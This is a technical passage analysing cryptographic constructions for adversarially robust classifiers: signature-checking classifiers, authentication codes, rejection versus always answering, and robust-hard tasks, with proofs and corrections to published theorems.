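The objection that a fixed key gives the learner extra information has a simple answer, which Garg and colleagues do not consider: write the same verification key, unencoded, into every example. The challenger draws one key pair when the game begins, and every input has the form $(x, \sigma, \mathsf{vk})$. The learner copies $\mathsf{vk}$ from the first training example into the classifier, which from then on ignores the key in the test input:

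$$h_{\mathsf{vk}}(x, \sigma, c) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } x \text{ under } \mathsf{vk}, \\ \star & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gluch and colleagues published a related arrangement. They build tasks to study defences that compute after seeing the input. Every input in these tasks includes the public parameters unencrypted, and in one task these parameters include a verification key. The source of examples holds the signing key, so signatures can be obtained only from samples.

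The variant works with samples alone, and one example is enough to learn the key. An attacker with any budget gains nothing by swapping keys because the classifier never reads $c$. The variant needs no code, and its input shrinks to 1,936 bits.

The proof of Theorem 8 needs two changes to cover this variant. Suppose an efficient attacker $A$ draws at most $q$ examples during the game. The forger $F$ receives $\mathsf{vk}$ from its challenger, draws $q + 1$ images from the base task, and requests a signature on each. It uses one as the test example and the rest to answer $A$'s requests for data. The signature scheme must therefore stay secure after many signatures. When $A$ submits $(x', \sigma', c')$ and wins, there are three possibilities:

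- $x' = x$, and the classifier was already wrong on $x$. This has probability at most $\alpha$.
- $x'$ is one of the $q$ other images, lies within the budget of $x$, and gets a label other than $y$. Call the probability that such an image turns up $\kappa$.
- $x'$ is an image that the challenger never signed, so $F$ has a forgery.

Adding these gives

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \alpha + \kappa + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

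The new term $\kappa$ is the chance that the copying attack is available. It is zero if the budget is smaller than the distance from $x$ to the nearest legitimate image that $h$ labels differently from $y$. For digits 100 pixels apart, this proves nothing useful, because the exhaustive search for a signature is only guaranteed to succeed with a budget of at least 396 flips, and copying typically works at that budget too.

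An encoded serial number removes $\kappa$ almost entirely. For each example, the sampler draws a random 128-bit string $r$, signs the pair $(x, r)$ instead of $x$ alone, and adds an encoding of $r$ to the input. The classifier decodes $r$ and checks the signature on the pair. If the attacker stays within the code's error rate, the decoder recovers the original $r$. A signature copied from another example then fails, unless that example happens to have the same serial number, which has probability at most $q \cdot 2^{-128}$ over all $q$ examples. So

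$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \alpha + q \cdot 2^{-128} + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

With a codeword of 8,192 bits for $r$, the separation again covers budgets from 396 to 819. The input grows to 10,128 bits, longer than in the published construction. In that construction, the encoded fresh key both supplies the key and ties the signature to one particular example.

The serial number does not restore public samplability. Every example still has to come from someone who holds the signing key.

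### A secret key inside the classifier

The remaining option is to give up public verification. A message authentication code uses one secret key to make and check a short tag for a message. The data source and the classifier share the key, each input consists of an image and its tag, and the classifier rejects the input if the tag is wrong. The key can't be part of the input, because an attacker who reads it can make tags. It can't be learnable from samples either, because the attacker can also draw samples. Someone therefore has to give it to the learner privately.

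Some of these codes are secure against unbounded attackers. *Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (2003) credits Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane with the first such code that was easy to compute. It credits Wegman and Carter's *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981) with the standard form, in which the tag is a secret hash of the message plus a secret pad.

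The simplest case fits on a few lines. Let messages, tags and both parts of the key $(a, k)$ be numbers from 0 to 6, and let the tag of $x$ be $ax + k$ modulo 7. If the key is $(3, 5)$, the message 2 has the tag $3 \cdot 2 + 5 = 11$, which is 4 modulo 7. An attacker who sees this message and tag can list every key that fits:

| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
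| Tag of the message 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All seven keys are equally likely, and each gives a different tag for the message 3. The attacker's chance of guessing the correct tag is 1/7, however long it computes.

Dodis and Miles (2013), in *One-Time MACs, (XOR)Universal hashing, Weak Keys*, prove the same for long messages. For a 784-bit image and 128-bit tags, their formula works as follows. Pad the image to 896 bits and split it into seven blocks $x_1, \dots, x_7$. Treat each block as an element of a finite field with $2^{128}$ elements, in which addition is bitwise exclusive-or. The key consists of two random field elements, $a$ and $k$, and the tag is

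$$t = a x_1 + a^2 x_2 + \dots + a^7 x_7 + k.$$

The tag $t$ reveals nothing about $a$, because exactly one $k$ fits each $a$. Suppose the attacker submits another image $x'$ with a tag $t'$. Subtracting the two tag equations eliminates $k$ and leaves a polynomial equation in $a$ of degree at most 7. Because the images differ in at least one block, the equation is nontrivial and has at most seven solutions. The forgery succeeds only if the random $a$ is one of them, which has probability at most $7 \cdot 2^{-128}$.

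Dodis and Miles do not apply this to classifiers, but the step is short. Suppose an unbounded attacker sees one tagged image, draws no other examples, and tries at most $v$ altered inputs on the classifier, including its final submission. Each attempt with a changed image succeeds for at most seven values of $a$, so

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \alpha + 7v \cdot 2^{-128}.$$

Even with $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) attempts, the second term is around $2 \times 10^{-26}$. The bound holds for every budget without a hardness assumption, so the unbounded attacker also fails and there is no separation.

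An unbounded attacker can list all $2^{128}$ candidate tags as easily as it lists candidate signatures, but without a public verification key it can test them only by querying the classifier. If it may make $2^{128}$ queries, it finds the right tag and wins. Signature schemes that need no computational assumptions can't offer public verification either. According to *Unconditionally secure signature schemes revisited* (Swanson and Stinson, 2016), they must keep their verification algorithms secret and give each user a different one for each signer.

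The attacker's samples also have to be limited. In the small example, a second message and tag under the same key would give the attacker two equations in two unknowns, enough to solve for the key. Wegman and Carter's form avoids this by using a new pad for each message while keeping the same hash. For a million examples, the classifier has to store 16 megabytes of 128-bit pads alone. The copying attack also works again as soon as the attacker can draw other tagged examples.

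Practical authentication codes instead reuse one short key for many messages, and are secure only against efficient attackers. An unbounded attacker that has drawn a few examples can try every key, keep the one that reproduces all the tags, and then forge new tags. The separation can therefore exist without a public key. It depends on whether the attacker has enough information to recognise a valid tag or signature, which a public verification key always provides and enough samples or queries can also provide.

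An attacker who can read the classifier's parameters defeats any of these codes by finding the secret key and computing the correct tag for $x'$, winning with at most $12 + 128 = 140$ flips. This takes almost no computation, so efficient and unbounded attackers do equally well. A secret key is therefore unsuitable for a model whose parameters are public. Gluch and colleagues' definition of a defence lets the defender publish the model and the rule for detecting attacks but keep secret a string that the rule uses. That string could be an authentication key, but then people who download the model couldn't run the check themselves.

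The table gives typical numbers of flips in the worked example, and the numbers for copying assume that the nearest image of another digit is 100 pixels away.

| Placement | What the learner receives | Who can generate examples | Attack open to an efficient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verification key, given to the classifier | Samples and the key | Holder of the signing key | Copy another signed example: 292 |
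| Fresh key, in plain view | Samples | Anyone | Swap the key: 588, or 13 with the extra-bit scheme |
| Fresh key, encoded | Samples | Anyone | Swap the key: 3,500 |
| Fixed verification key, repeated in every example | Samples | Holder of the signing key | Copy another signed example: 292 |
| Secret key inside the classifier | Samples and the secret key | Holder of the secret key | Read the key from the parameters: 76 |

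## What if the classifier must always give a label?

The rejecting construction protects a classifier by letting it refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some classifiers don't have this option, such as one that reads traffic signs in real time and must output a label even if the input looks tampered with. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that refuses suspicious inputs without trying to recover the correct label. Its intended uses nevertheless include autonomous driving, along with biometric access control. Refusal suits access control because a door can stay locked, but a car that gets no label still has to brake or drive on.

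### Why the signature check needs the option to reject

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) divides the responses to a missing label into two groups. The system can give up some availability, for example by taking no action or asking a human. Or it can get a label from a fallback, such as a simpler and more robust model or, in the extreme case, a constant or random label. If the classifier abstains on a fraction $a$ of inputs, the average utility of a system with such a fallback is

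$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Flipping a single bit in the image or signature of a signed input causes a rejection, so an attacker can push $a$ almost to 1, and then only the fallback matters.

The obvious fallbacks all do badly on the signed handwritten digits in the worked example. If the classifier outputs $h(x)$ even when the check fails, the signature makes no difference, and 12 flips still cause a wrong label. If it outputs a fixed digit, one flip causes a wrong label for every image of any other digit, or about 90% of images. If it outputs a random digit, one flip causes a wrong label equally often.

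A short argument, which is not in Garg and colleagues' paper, shows that no better fallback can solve the problem in general. In the five-bit majority task, the only legitimate messages are 00000 and 11111. Suppose each comes with a 384-bit signature and a key encoded in 8,192 bits. The attacker picks one of the two messages at random, writes it over the original, and overwrites the signature with random bits. This changes at most $5 + 384 = 389$ bits. The classifier now receives a random message, a random string and a key unrelated to the message. None of these depends on the original label, so any classifier that must answer is wrong half the time, even with unlimited computing power. On the same inputs, a classifier that may reject withstands efficient attackers who flip up to 819 bits.

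Encoding the message with an error-correcting code would stop this attack, but it would also stop an unbounded attacker, because the classifier could decode the original message and label it. There would then be no separation between efficient and unbounded attackers. Garg and colleagues instead make the label depend on the signature.

### The always-answering construction

The construction starts from any distribution over pairs of a message $x$ and a label $y$ in which the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. The following procedure produces one example:

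1. Draw $x$ and $y$, and generate a new signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and verification key $\mathsf{vk}$.
2. If $y = 1$, sign $x$ with $\mathsf{sk}$ and call the signature $\sigma$. If $y = 0$, let $\sigma$ be a random string of the same length $\ell(n)$ that is not a valid signature on $x$.
3. Encode the message and the verification key as codewords $[x]$ and $[\mathsf{vk}]$ of $n$ bits each.
4. Output $[x]$, then $n$ copies of $\sigma$, then $[\mathsf{vk}]$ as the input, with $y$ as its label.

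An invalid string is easy to find in the second step because a random string almost never passes verification. Otherwise, an attacker could forge signatures by guessing.

The classifier decodes the message and the key and checks every copy of the signature. It answers 1 if at least one copy is valid:

$$h_n(c, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n, c') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } \sigma_i \text{ is a valid signature on } \mathrm{Decode}(c) \text{ under } \mathrm{Decode}(c'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

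Without the codes, flipping one bit of the message or the key would invalidate all the copies and turn a 1 into a 0. With only one copy of the signature, flipping one of its bits would do the same. An error-correcting code could protect the signature too, but then an unbounded attacker could not replace it within the budget either. The signature is instead repeated $n$ times, and one valid copy is enough, so an attacker must flip at least one bit in every copy to remove the valid signatures but only has to change one copy to add one.

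Unlike the rejecting construction, this one does not work with every base task, which Garg and colleagues list as a drawback. Only the signature matters, so the message could be random noise and the label a coin toss. The classifier also needs no training examples, because it consists entirely of public algorithms. The construction proves that a separation is possible without rejection, but it doesn't help the car, because whether a traffic sign means "stop" does not depend on whether it carries a valid signature.

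### Theorem 14 and its proof

Theorem 14 of the 2019 paper states that $h_n$ has zero risk and that, for every polynomial limit $s$ on the attacker's size, there is a negligible function such that

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathsf{er} \cdot n,\, s}(h_n) \le \mathrm{negl}(n), \qquad \text{while} \qquad \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\ell(n)}(h_n) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

As before, $\mathsf{er}$ is the error rate of the code. (In the 2020 version this is Theorem 8, the number that the 2019 paper gives to the theorem about the rejecting construction.)

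The risk is zero because, on untouched inputs, the copies pass verification exactly when the label is 1. For the first inequality, suppose an efficient attacker $A$ flips at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ bits. The decoder can then correct the errors in both codewords, so the classifier recovers the original $x$ and $\mathsf{vk}$. The rest of the proof depends on the label.

**If the label is 1**, all $n$ copies start out valid, and $A$ must flip at least $n$ bits to invalidate them all. This is more than $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$, so at least one copy stays intact and the classifier outputs 1. This half of the proof uses no hardness assumption, so it also holds against unbounded attackers.

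**If the label is 0**, none of the copies is valid, and $A$ has to produce one that is. The example contains no valid signature on $x$, so $A$ must forge one. The proof turns $A$ into a forger $F$, which receives $\mathsf{vk}$ from its challenger and draws a pair $(x, y)$. If $y = 1$, $F$ gives up. Otherwise it builds the example by itself, since an example with label 0 requires no signing key, and passes it to $A$. It then checks all $n$ copies in $A$'s output and submits any that is valid for $x$. $A$ can win only when $y = 0$, and whenever it wins, $F$ has a forgery. Therefore

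$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \Pr[F \text{ forges}],$$

and the right-hand side is negligible.

The published proof swaps the two labels at this point. It correctly shows that the attacker can win only if $y = 0$, but then concludes that $y$ "must be 1". It also makes the forger give up when $y = 0$, the only case in which the forger can succeed. Garg and colleagues kept both slips in the 2020 version. The final inequality uses the correct label, so the theorem still holds.

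In the paper, $F$ requests a signature on the all-zeros message and never uses it. This leaves a smaller gap, because a signature on $x$ doesn't count as a forgery if $x$ is also all zeros. $F$ can avoid this by drawing $x$ first and requesting a signature on some other message.

To prove the second inequality, consider an unbounded attacker that leaves examples with label 1 unchanged. If the label is 0, the attacker searches the $2^{\ell(n)}$ possible strings until it finds a valid signature on $x$, then writes that signature over the first copy. Overwriting the copy flips at most $\ell(n)$ bits, and the classifier then outputs 1. The attacker therefore succeeds on every example with label 0, which is half of all examples.

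### An attack that works in one direction

Within a budget of $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$, even an unbounded attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so an answer of 0 is always correct and the only possible error is answering 1 when the correct label is 0. Garg and colleagues comment that an adversarial risk of 1/2 makes the classifier's decisions meaningless, because a coin toss is right equally often. That is accurate if the attacker tampers with every input, since the answer is then always 1.

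If the attacker tampers with only a fraction $p$ of inputs, the answer 1 also remains informative. Correct answers of 1 make up half of all inputs and false ones make up $p/2$, so an answer of 1 is correct with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + p/2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

For $p = 10\%$ this is about 91%. The weakness comes from accepting a single valid copy, and a majority vote over the copies would withstand the same attack.

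With the worked example's codewords of 8,192 bits and signatures of 384 bits, the input has $2 \cdot 8{,}192 + 8{,}192 \cdot 384 = 3{,}162{,}112$ bits, or about 395 kilobytes. The guarantee against efficient attackers covers 819 flips, as in the rejecting construction, but this is now 0.03% of the input instead of 9%. For the proof, 820 copies of the signature would be enough, since 819 flips can't damage all of them, and the input would shrink to 331,264 bits.

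The guarantee also ends more abruptly. In the rejecting construction, an attacker who damages the codeword beyond repair may only cause a rejection. Here, if the decoder gives up after more than 819 errors, the check fails and the classifier answers 0. Anyone can therefore turn a 1 into a 0 with 820 random flips in one codeword. Turning a 0 into a 1 without forging usually means swapping the key and signing $x$ with a new one, which takes about 3,500 flips. The resulting adversarial risks, which are not from Garg and colleagues, are:

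| Budget in bits | Efficient attacker | Unbounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 383 | negligible | up to 1/2, and close to it from about 210 |
| 384 to 819 | negligible | 1/2 |
| 820 to about 3,500 | at least 1/2 | 1 |
| above about 3,500 | close to 1 | 1 |

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr uses a search to turn a detector, which can reject inputs, into a classifier that never rejects. This limits the value of the option to reject when computing time doesn't matter, even though the signature constructions suggest that an existing task needs it. If the detector has risk $\alpha$ and robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$, the classifier has risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. When the search finds no accepted input, the classifier outputs a random label.

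To see why this works, suppose the new classifier mislabels some $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of a legitimate input $x$. There are three possibilities:

- The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ and mislabels it.
- The detector rejects $\hat{x}$, and the search finds an accepted input $x'$ with a wrong label. Since $x'$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
- The search finds nothing. Since $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, the detector must reject $x$, which is an error on an untouched input.

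In each case the detector fails on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, so the classifier fails on no more examples than the detector does. Tramèr compares this to the standard fact that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of one it labels differently.

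Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy on small colour photographs at a distance of 2.9. This implies an inefficient classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr attributes most of these results to weak testing, because few of the papers tried attacks designed against the detector itself. For defences with proofs, the results agreed well with the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% on the same kind of photographs, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice the distance.

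The theorem gives no guarantee for the signed majority task when the classifier outputs the first bit. Every example has forged inputs with wrong labels at a distance of 819, so $\beta = 1$.

One might hope for a version of the theorem in which both risks are against efficient attackers. The attack with 389 flips rules this out. The signed classifier that may reject has negligible adversarial risk up to 819 flips, but at half that distance, 409, every classifier that must answer is wrong at least half the time. Replacing one half by another fixed fraction would not help, because a longer codeword raises the 819 without limit and leaves the 389 unchanged. Against efficient attackers, then, the option to reject can be worth far more than a factor of two. (This argument is not in Tramèr's paper.)

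Tramèr's search, which already failed on signed images, can do no better than random guessing on this task. Suppose each of the 32 possible five-bit messages has exactly one valid signature, and an attacker flips one bit of the signature on 11111. All 32 signed messages are within 409 flips of the altered input, and 16 of them begin with 0, so a search that picks one at random gives the wrong answer half the time.

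The theorem still applies at smaller distances. If signatures look like random strings, the nearest forged input with a wrong label is typically about 175 flips away, so a search within about 85 flips would be safe but still infeasible.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (*Two Heads are Better than One*, 2023) use Tramèr's ideas to build a defence. Their learner receives the unlabelled test inputs, including any changes by the attacker, before it chooses a classifier, and it may also reject inputs. For data that some classifier can label robustly up to a distance of $2\varepsilon$, they show that access to the test inputs is enough to handle attacks of size $\varepsilon$, and that adding rejection raises this to $3\varepsilon$. However, their algorithm is inefficient and may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical method based on it reached 73.9% accuracy under attack on a standard set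 of photographs, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result.

### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting an attack with correcting its effects when all parties have limited computing power. A trainer publishes a model $f$, an attacker who has seen it submits a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch. With high probability, either $f$ is wrong on at most a small fraction of the batch or the defender flags it. In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies its own labels, and the guarantee covers those labels instead of $f$'s. Neither kind of defence may flag natural inputs often.

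Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a classification task has a detector-based defence exactly when it has a mitigator-based one. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the labels from $f$ along with its flag. A detector built from a mitigator runs the mitigator and flags the batch if the mitigator does, or if the mitigator's labels differ from those of $f$ on too many inputs.

Suppose $f$ and the mitigator each mislabel at most 5 of 100 natural inputs. They then disagree on at most 10, so the detector can tolerate 10 disagreements without raising false alarms. If an attacker's batch passes this test and the mitigator is wrong on at most 5 inputs, $f$ is wrong on at most 15. The comparison works because each input has only one correct label. In generative tasks, two different answers can both be correct, so the equivalence fails.

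Unlike Tramèr's search, these conversions are efficient in both computing time and data. But they don't provide the label that the car needs, because mitigation still lets the defender flag the batch. A mitigator built from a detector flags the batch whenever the detector would, and otherwise repeats the answers from $f$.

Gluch and Goldwasser also use a different attack model, in which the attacker can submit any inputs, so there is no original input and no budget. They do not discuss the rejecting construction, but it offers no protection in this setting because the attacker can sign any mislabelled image with a new key. Fixing the verification key would not be enough, because the attacker could still collect genuine signed examples and submit the ones that $f$ gets wrong. At the 1.5% error rate in the digit example, that is about one in every 67.

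## Does an unbounded attacker defeat every classifier, or only the one that was built?

Both theorems of Garg and colleagues describe one classifier, which resists efficient attackers but not unbounded ones. They leave open whether another classifier for the same task would resist both. For a given signed task and budget, one can make three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **One classifier:** unbounded attackers fool the particular classifier that resists efficient attackers.
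- **Every learner:** unbounded attackers fool every accurate classifier that a polynomial-time learner can produce from examples.
- **Every classifier:** unbounded attackers fool every accurate classifier, including those that no efficient learner could find and those that take exponential time to run.

### Two accounts of the same result

Garg and colleagues claim only that an unbounded attacker defeats the classifier they built in their main construction. They acknowledge that other classifiers for the same task may withstand unbounded attackers. Gluch and colleagues, in their survey of related work, instead say that Garg and colleagues' paper uses signatures to build classifiers that resist polynomial-time attackers "although no classifier is robust against unbounded ones". Neither theorem includes this claim about every classifier.

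An example that is in neither paper shows that the difference matters. Each input of the base task is 10,001 copies of a single bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is that bit. The inputs are signed as in the rejecting construction, with the 384-bit signatures and 8,192-bit codewords of the worked example. A classifier that checks the signature and then outputs the first bit resists efficient attackers up to 819 flips. An unbounded attacker can always fool it with 385 flips, by flipping the first bit and forging a signature. But a classifier that ignores the signature and outputs the majority of the 10,001 bits withstands 5,000 flips from any attacker. At budgets from 385 to 819 flips, the one-classifier claim is therefore true and the other two are false.

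### A majority vote in the always-answering construction

The always-answering construction has the same weakness. Its classifier $h_n$ outputs 1 if at least one of the $n$ copies of the signature is valid, so an unbounded attacker has to forge only one. A classifier $m_n$ that decodes the message and the key in the same way, but outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid, resists unbounded attackers. The proof below is not in Garg and colleagues' paper.

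Suppose an attacker flips at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ bits, where $\mathsf{er}$ is the code's error rate. Both codewords still decode correctly, and the attacker has changed at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ copies, since changing a copy takes at least one flip. If the label is 1, all copies were valid and at least $(1-\mathsf{er})n$ still are. If the label is 0, no copies were valid and at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ are now. The vote is therefore correct whenever $\mathsf{er} < 1/2$.

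Every code satisfies this condition. If a code could correct errors in half of its positions, an attacker could take two codewords and build a string halfway between them. The decoder would have to recover both messages from that one string, which is impossible. Hence

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathsf{er} \cdot n}(m_n) = 0$$

against unbounded attackers, with no hardness assumption. With 8,192 copies and 819 flips, at least 7,373 copies keep their original status. (The vote does need many copies. With 820, which are enough for the proof of Theorem 14, it withstands only 409 flips.)

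The majority classifier consists of public algorithms, so a learner can output it without using any data. The claims that an unbounded attacker defeats every learner and every classifier are therefore both false for this task, and Gluch and colleagues' summary does not fit the task.

### Robust-hard tasks and Corollary 9

Garg and colleagues did not try to show that an unbounded attacker defeats every classifier. They explain that a robust classifier exists in natural settings because the true labelling is itself robust, as when a person labels a slightly altered photograph the same way as the original. They instead ask whether every polynomial-time learner can be forced to produce a vulnerable classifier, and they answer by applying the rejecting construction to a base task that is already hard to learn robustly.

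They call a task robust-hard for a budget $b$ if every polynomial-time learner $L$ has $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_b(L) \ge 1 - \mathrm{negl}(n)$ against unbounded attackers. Corollary 9 states that if the base task is robust-hard, every polynomial-time learner for the signed task satisfies

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b+\ell(n)}(L) \ge 1 - \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\ell(n)$ is the length of a signature. The signed classifier $h_n$ still resists efficient attackers whose budget grows in proportion to $n$.

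*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) presented the earliest of these tasks and proved it hard for learners that use only statistical averages of the data. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) extended the hardness to all polynomial-time learners under cryptographic assumptions.

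One of the tasks by Degwekar and colleagues is short enough to describe in full. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which has a secret key $k$ and returns one bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are independent coin tosses. To produce an example, draw a random label $y$ and a random string $z$, and output

$$\big(y,\ \mathrm{Encode}(z,\ F_k(z) \oplus y)\big).$$

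The term $F_k(z) \oplus y$ is $F_k(z)$ if $y = 0$ and the opposite bit if $y = 1$. A learner can classify these inputs perfectly by reading the first bit. An attacker can flip that bit, and then only the codeword carries information about the label. Someone who knows $k$ can decode the codeword even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of its bits, then compute $F_k(z)$ and recover $y$. An efficient learner without $k$ can't do better than guess.

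No task with two labels can satisfy the definition of robust-hard as written, so the definition needs a correction. A learner may ignore its data and return a classifier that always outputs the more common label. This classifier is right at least half the time and no attack can change its output, so its adversarial risk is at most 1/2. Degwekar and colleagues prove that no efficiently learned classifier beats guessing by more than a negligible amount on the attacked inputs. A bound close to 1 is possible only for learners that are accurate on untouched inputs.

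### From a learner for the signed task to a learner for the base task

Garg and colleagues say that Corollary 9 follows from Theorem 8 and the definition, but they don't give the steps. Theorem 8 is not enough by itself because it covers only classifiers that check the signature and then apply a base classifier, and a learner for the signed task may output a classifier that doesn't work this way. The missing step, worked out here, turns any learner $L$ for the signed task into a learner $L'$ for the base task. For simplicity, suppose that signing is deterministic, as in Lamport's scheme.

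1. $L'$ receives labelled examples of the base task. It generates a new key pair for each, signs the input and attaches the signature and the encoded verification key.
2. It runs $L$ on these signed examples and obtains a classifier $g$.
3. It generates one more key pair, $\mathsf{sk}^*$ and $\mathsf{vk}^*$, and outputs the classifier $g'(x) = g\big(x, \mathrm{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}^*, x), [\mathsf{vk}^*]\big)$.

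$L'$ runs in polynomial time, and its risk equals that of $L$ because every signed input it creates has the right distribution. Now suppose that, with probability $\beta$, some $x'$ within distance $b$ of the test input $x$ fools $g'$. In the game for the signed task, the test example has a key pair of its own, with the same distribution as $\mathsf{sk}^*$ and $\mathsf{vk}^*$. So with probability $\beta$ there is also an $x'$ that fools $g$ when it comes with its signature under the test example's key. Swapping in $x'$ and that signature changes at most $b + \ell(n)$ bits. An unbounded attacker doesn't have to find the signing key, since it can search all strings within this distance for one that fools $g$. Therefore

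$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b+\ell(n)}(L) \ge \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(L'),$$

with the signed task on the left and the base task on the right. If the base task defeats every efficient learner, it defeats $L'$, and so the signed task defeats $L$.

The classifier $g'$ may sign many inputs with one key. This would be unsafe for a one-time scheme, but the argument here doesn't use the security of the signatures. The argument requires a base task that grows with $n$, whereas Theorem 8 keeps the base task fixed. The proof of Theorem 8 still works as long as the length of the base inputs stays polynomial.

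### Learners that may reject

If $g$ sometimes rejects, so does $g'$. For the reduction to cover learners that may reject, the base task must therefore also defeat such learners. This case matters because the signed classifier $h_n$ itself rejects inputs. Degwekar and colleagues consider only classifiers that answer 0 or 1, and their tasks behave differently once rejection is allowed. The two arguments below are not in their paper.

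The task with the pseudorandom function does defeat learners that may reject. When an attacker flips the first bit of an input with label $y$, the result is

$$\big(1-y,\ \mathrm{Encode}(z,\ F_k(z) \oplus y)\big).$$

An untouched input with label $1-y$ has the same form, except that the last encoded bit is the opposite one. If $F_k$ were a truly random function and $z$ did not occur in the training data, this bit would be a fair coin toss in both cases. The altered input would then have exactly the distribution of an untouched input with label $1-y$. Training $g$ and running it is an efficient procedure, so replacing the random function with $F_k$ changes its behaviour only negligibly. Since $g$ labels untouched inputs correctly with probability $1 - \mathrm{Risk}(L)$, it must answer $1-y$ on altered inputs about as often. A learner that rejected the altered inputs would have to reject the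 untouched ones too. Hence

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{1}(L) \ge 1 - \mathrm{Risk}(L) - \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

for every polynomial-time learner for the base task. Combining this with the reduction gives a corrected version of Corollary 9. For every polynomial-time learner for the signed task, whether or not it rejects inputs,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{1+\ell(n)}(L) \ge 1 - \mathrm{Risk}(L) - \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

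Without signatures, this attack takes a single bit flip and no computation. With signatures, a classifier that checks the signature and outputs the first bit has negligible adversarial risk against efficient attackers. The claim about every learner is therefore true for this task, but the claim about every classifier is false. A classifier built by someone who knows $k$ can ignore both the signature and the first bit, and it withstands unbounded attackers until they flip more than an eighth of the message's codeword.

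Another task by Degwekar and colleagues relies on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, here the problem of recognising codewords of a random linear code after a few of their bits have been flipped. Inputs labelled 0 are codewords of length $8n$, and those labelled 1 are codewords with every bit inverted. The attacker flips fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ random bits, and an efficient learner that must choose a label can then only guess.

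A learner that may reject inputs has an easy defence. It can work out the code from the examples by solving linear equations with Gaussian elimination. It then labels exact codewords 0 and inverted codewords 1, and rejects everything else. To fool it, an attacker must turn an input of one class into an exact input of the other. An attacker with a budget of $\sqrt{n}$ cannot do this, because some classifier labels everything within that distance correctly, as Degwekar and colleagues prove. The rejecting learner therefore withstands even unbounded attackers at this budget, with or without signatures.

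Corollary 9 therefore depends on which robust-hard task is signed. Garg and colleagues cite the existing tasks as a group and don't check what happens when the learner can reject.

### A signed task that defeats every classifier

The every-classifier claim can also be true. The following task and proof are not taken from a source. To produce an example, draw a random 128-bit string $r$ and a random bit $y$, generate a new key pair, sign the message $(r, y)$, and output

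$$\big(r,\ y,\ \sigma,\ [\mathsf{vk}]\big)$$

with label $y$. This is the rejecting construction applied to a base task in which the label is written into the input. A classifier that checks the signature and outputs the label bit has zero risk. By Theorem 8, efficient attackers with a budget of $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ fool it with only negligible probability.

An unbounded attacker proceeds as follows:

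1. It decodes $\mathsf{vk}$ and lists every run of the key-generation algorithm that would have produced this verification key.
2. It picks one of these runs at random, weighted by its probability, and takes the signing key $\mathsf{sk}'$ from it.
3. It flips the label bit and replaces $\sigma$ with a signature on $(r, 1-y)$ under $\mathsf{sk}'$.

This changes at most $1 + \ell(n)$ bits. The result has exactly the distribution of an untouched input with label $1-y$: the string and the bit are uniformly random, and the keys and signature are what an honest signer would have produced. (Searching for any valid signature might not be enough. If a message has several, a classifier could be suspicious of the ones that honest signers never use.) Every classifier $g$ therefore answers $1-y$ on the altered input as often as it is correct on untouched inputs, and so

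$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{1+\ell(n)}(g) \ge 1 - \mathrm{Risk}(g).$$

This holds however long $g$ runs and whether or not it is allowed to reject inputs. A classifier with 1% risk loses at least 99% of the time. An inaccurate classifier is also vulnerable, because the attacker can return the input unchanged and win with probability $\mathrm{Risk}(g)$. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. With 384-bit signatures and 8,192-bit codewords, the separation covers budgets from 385 to 819.

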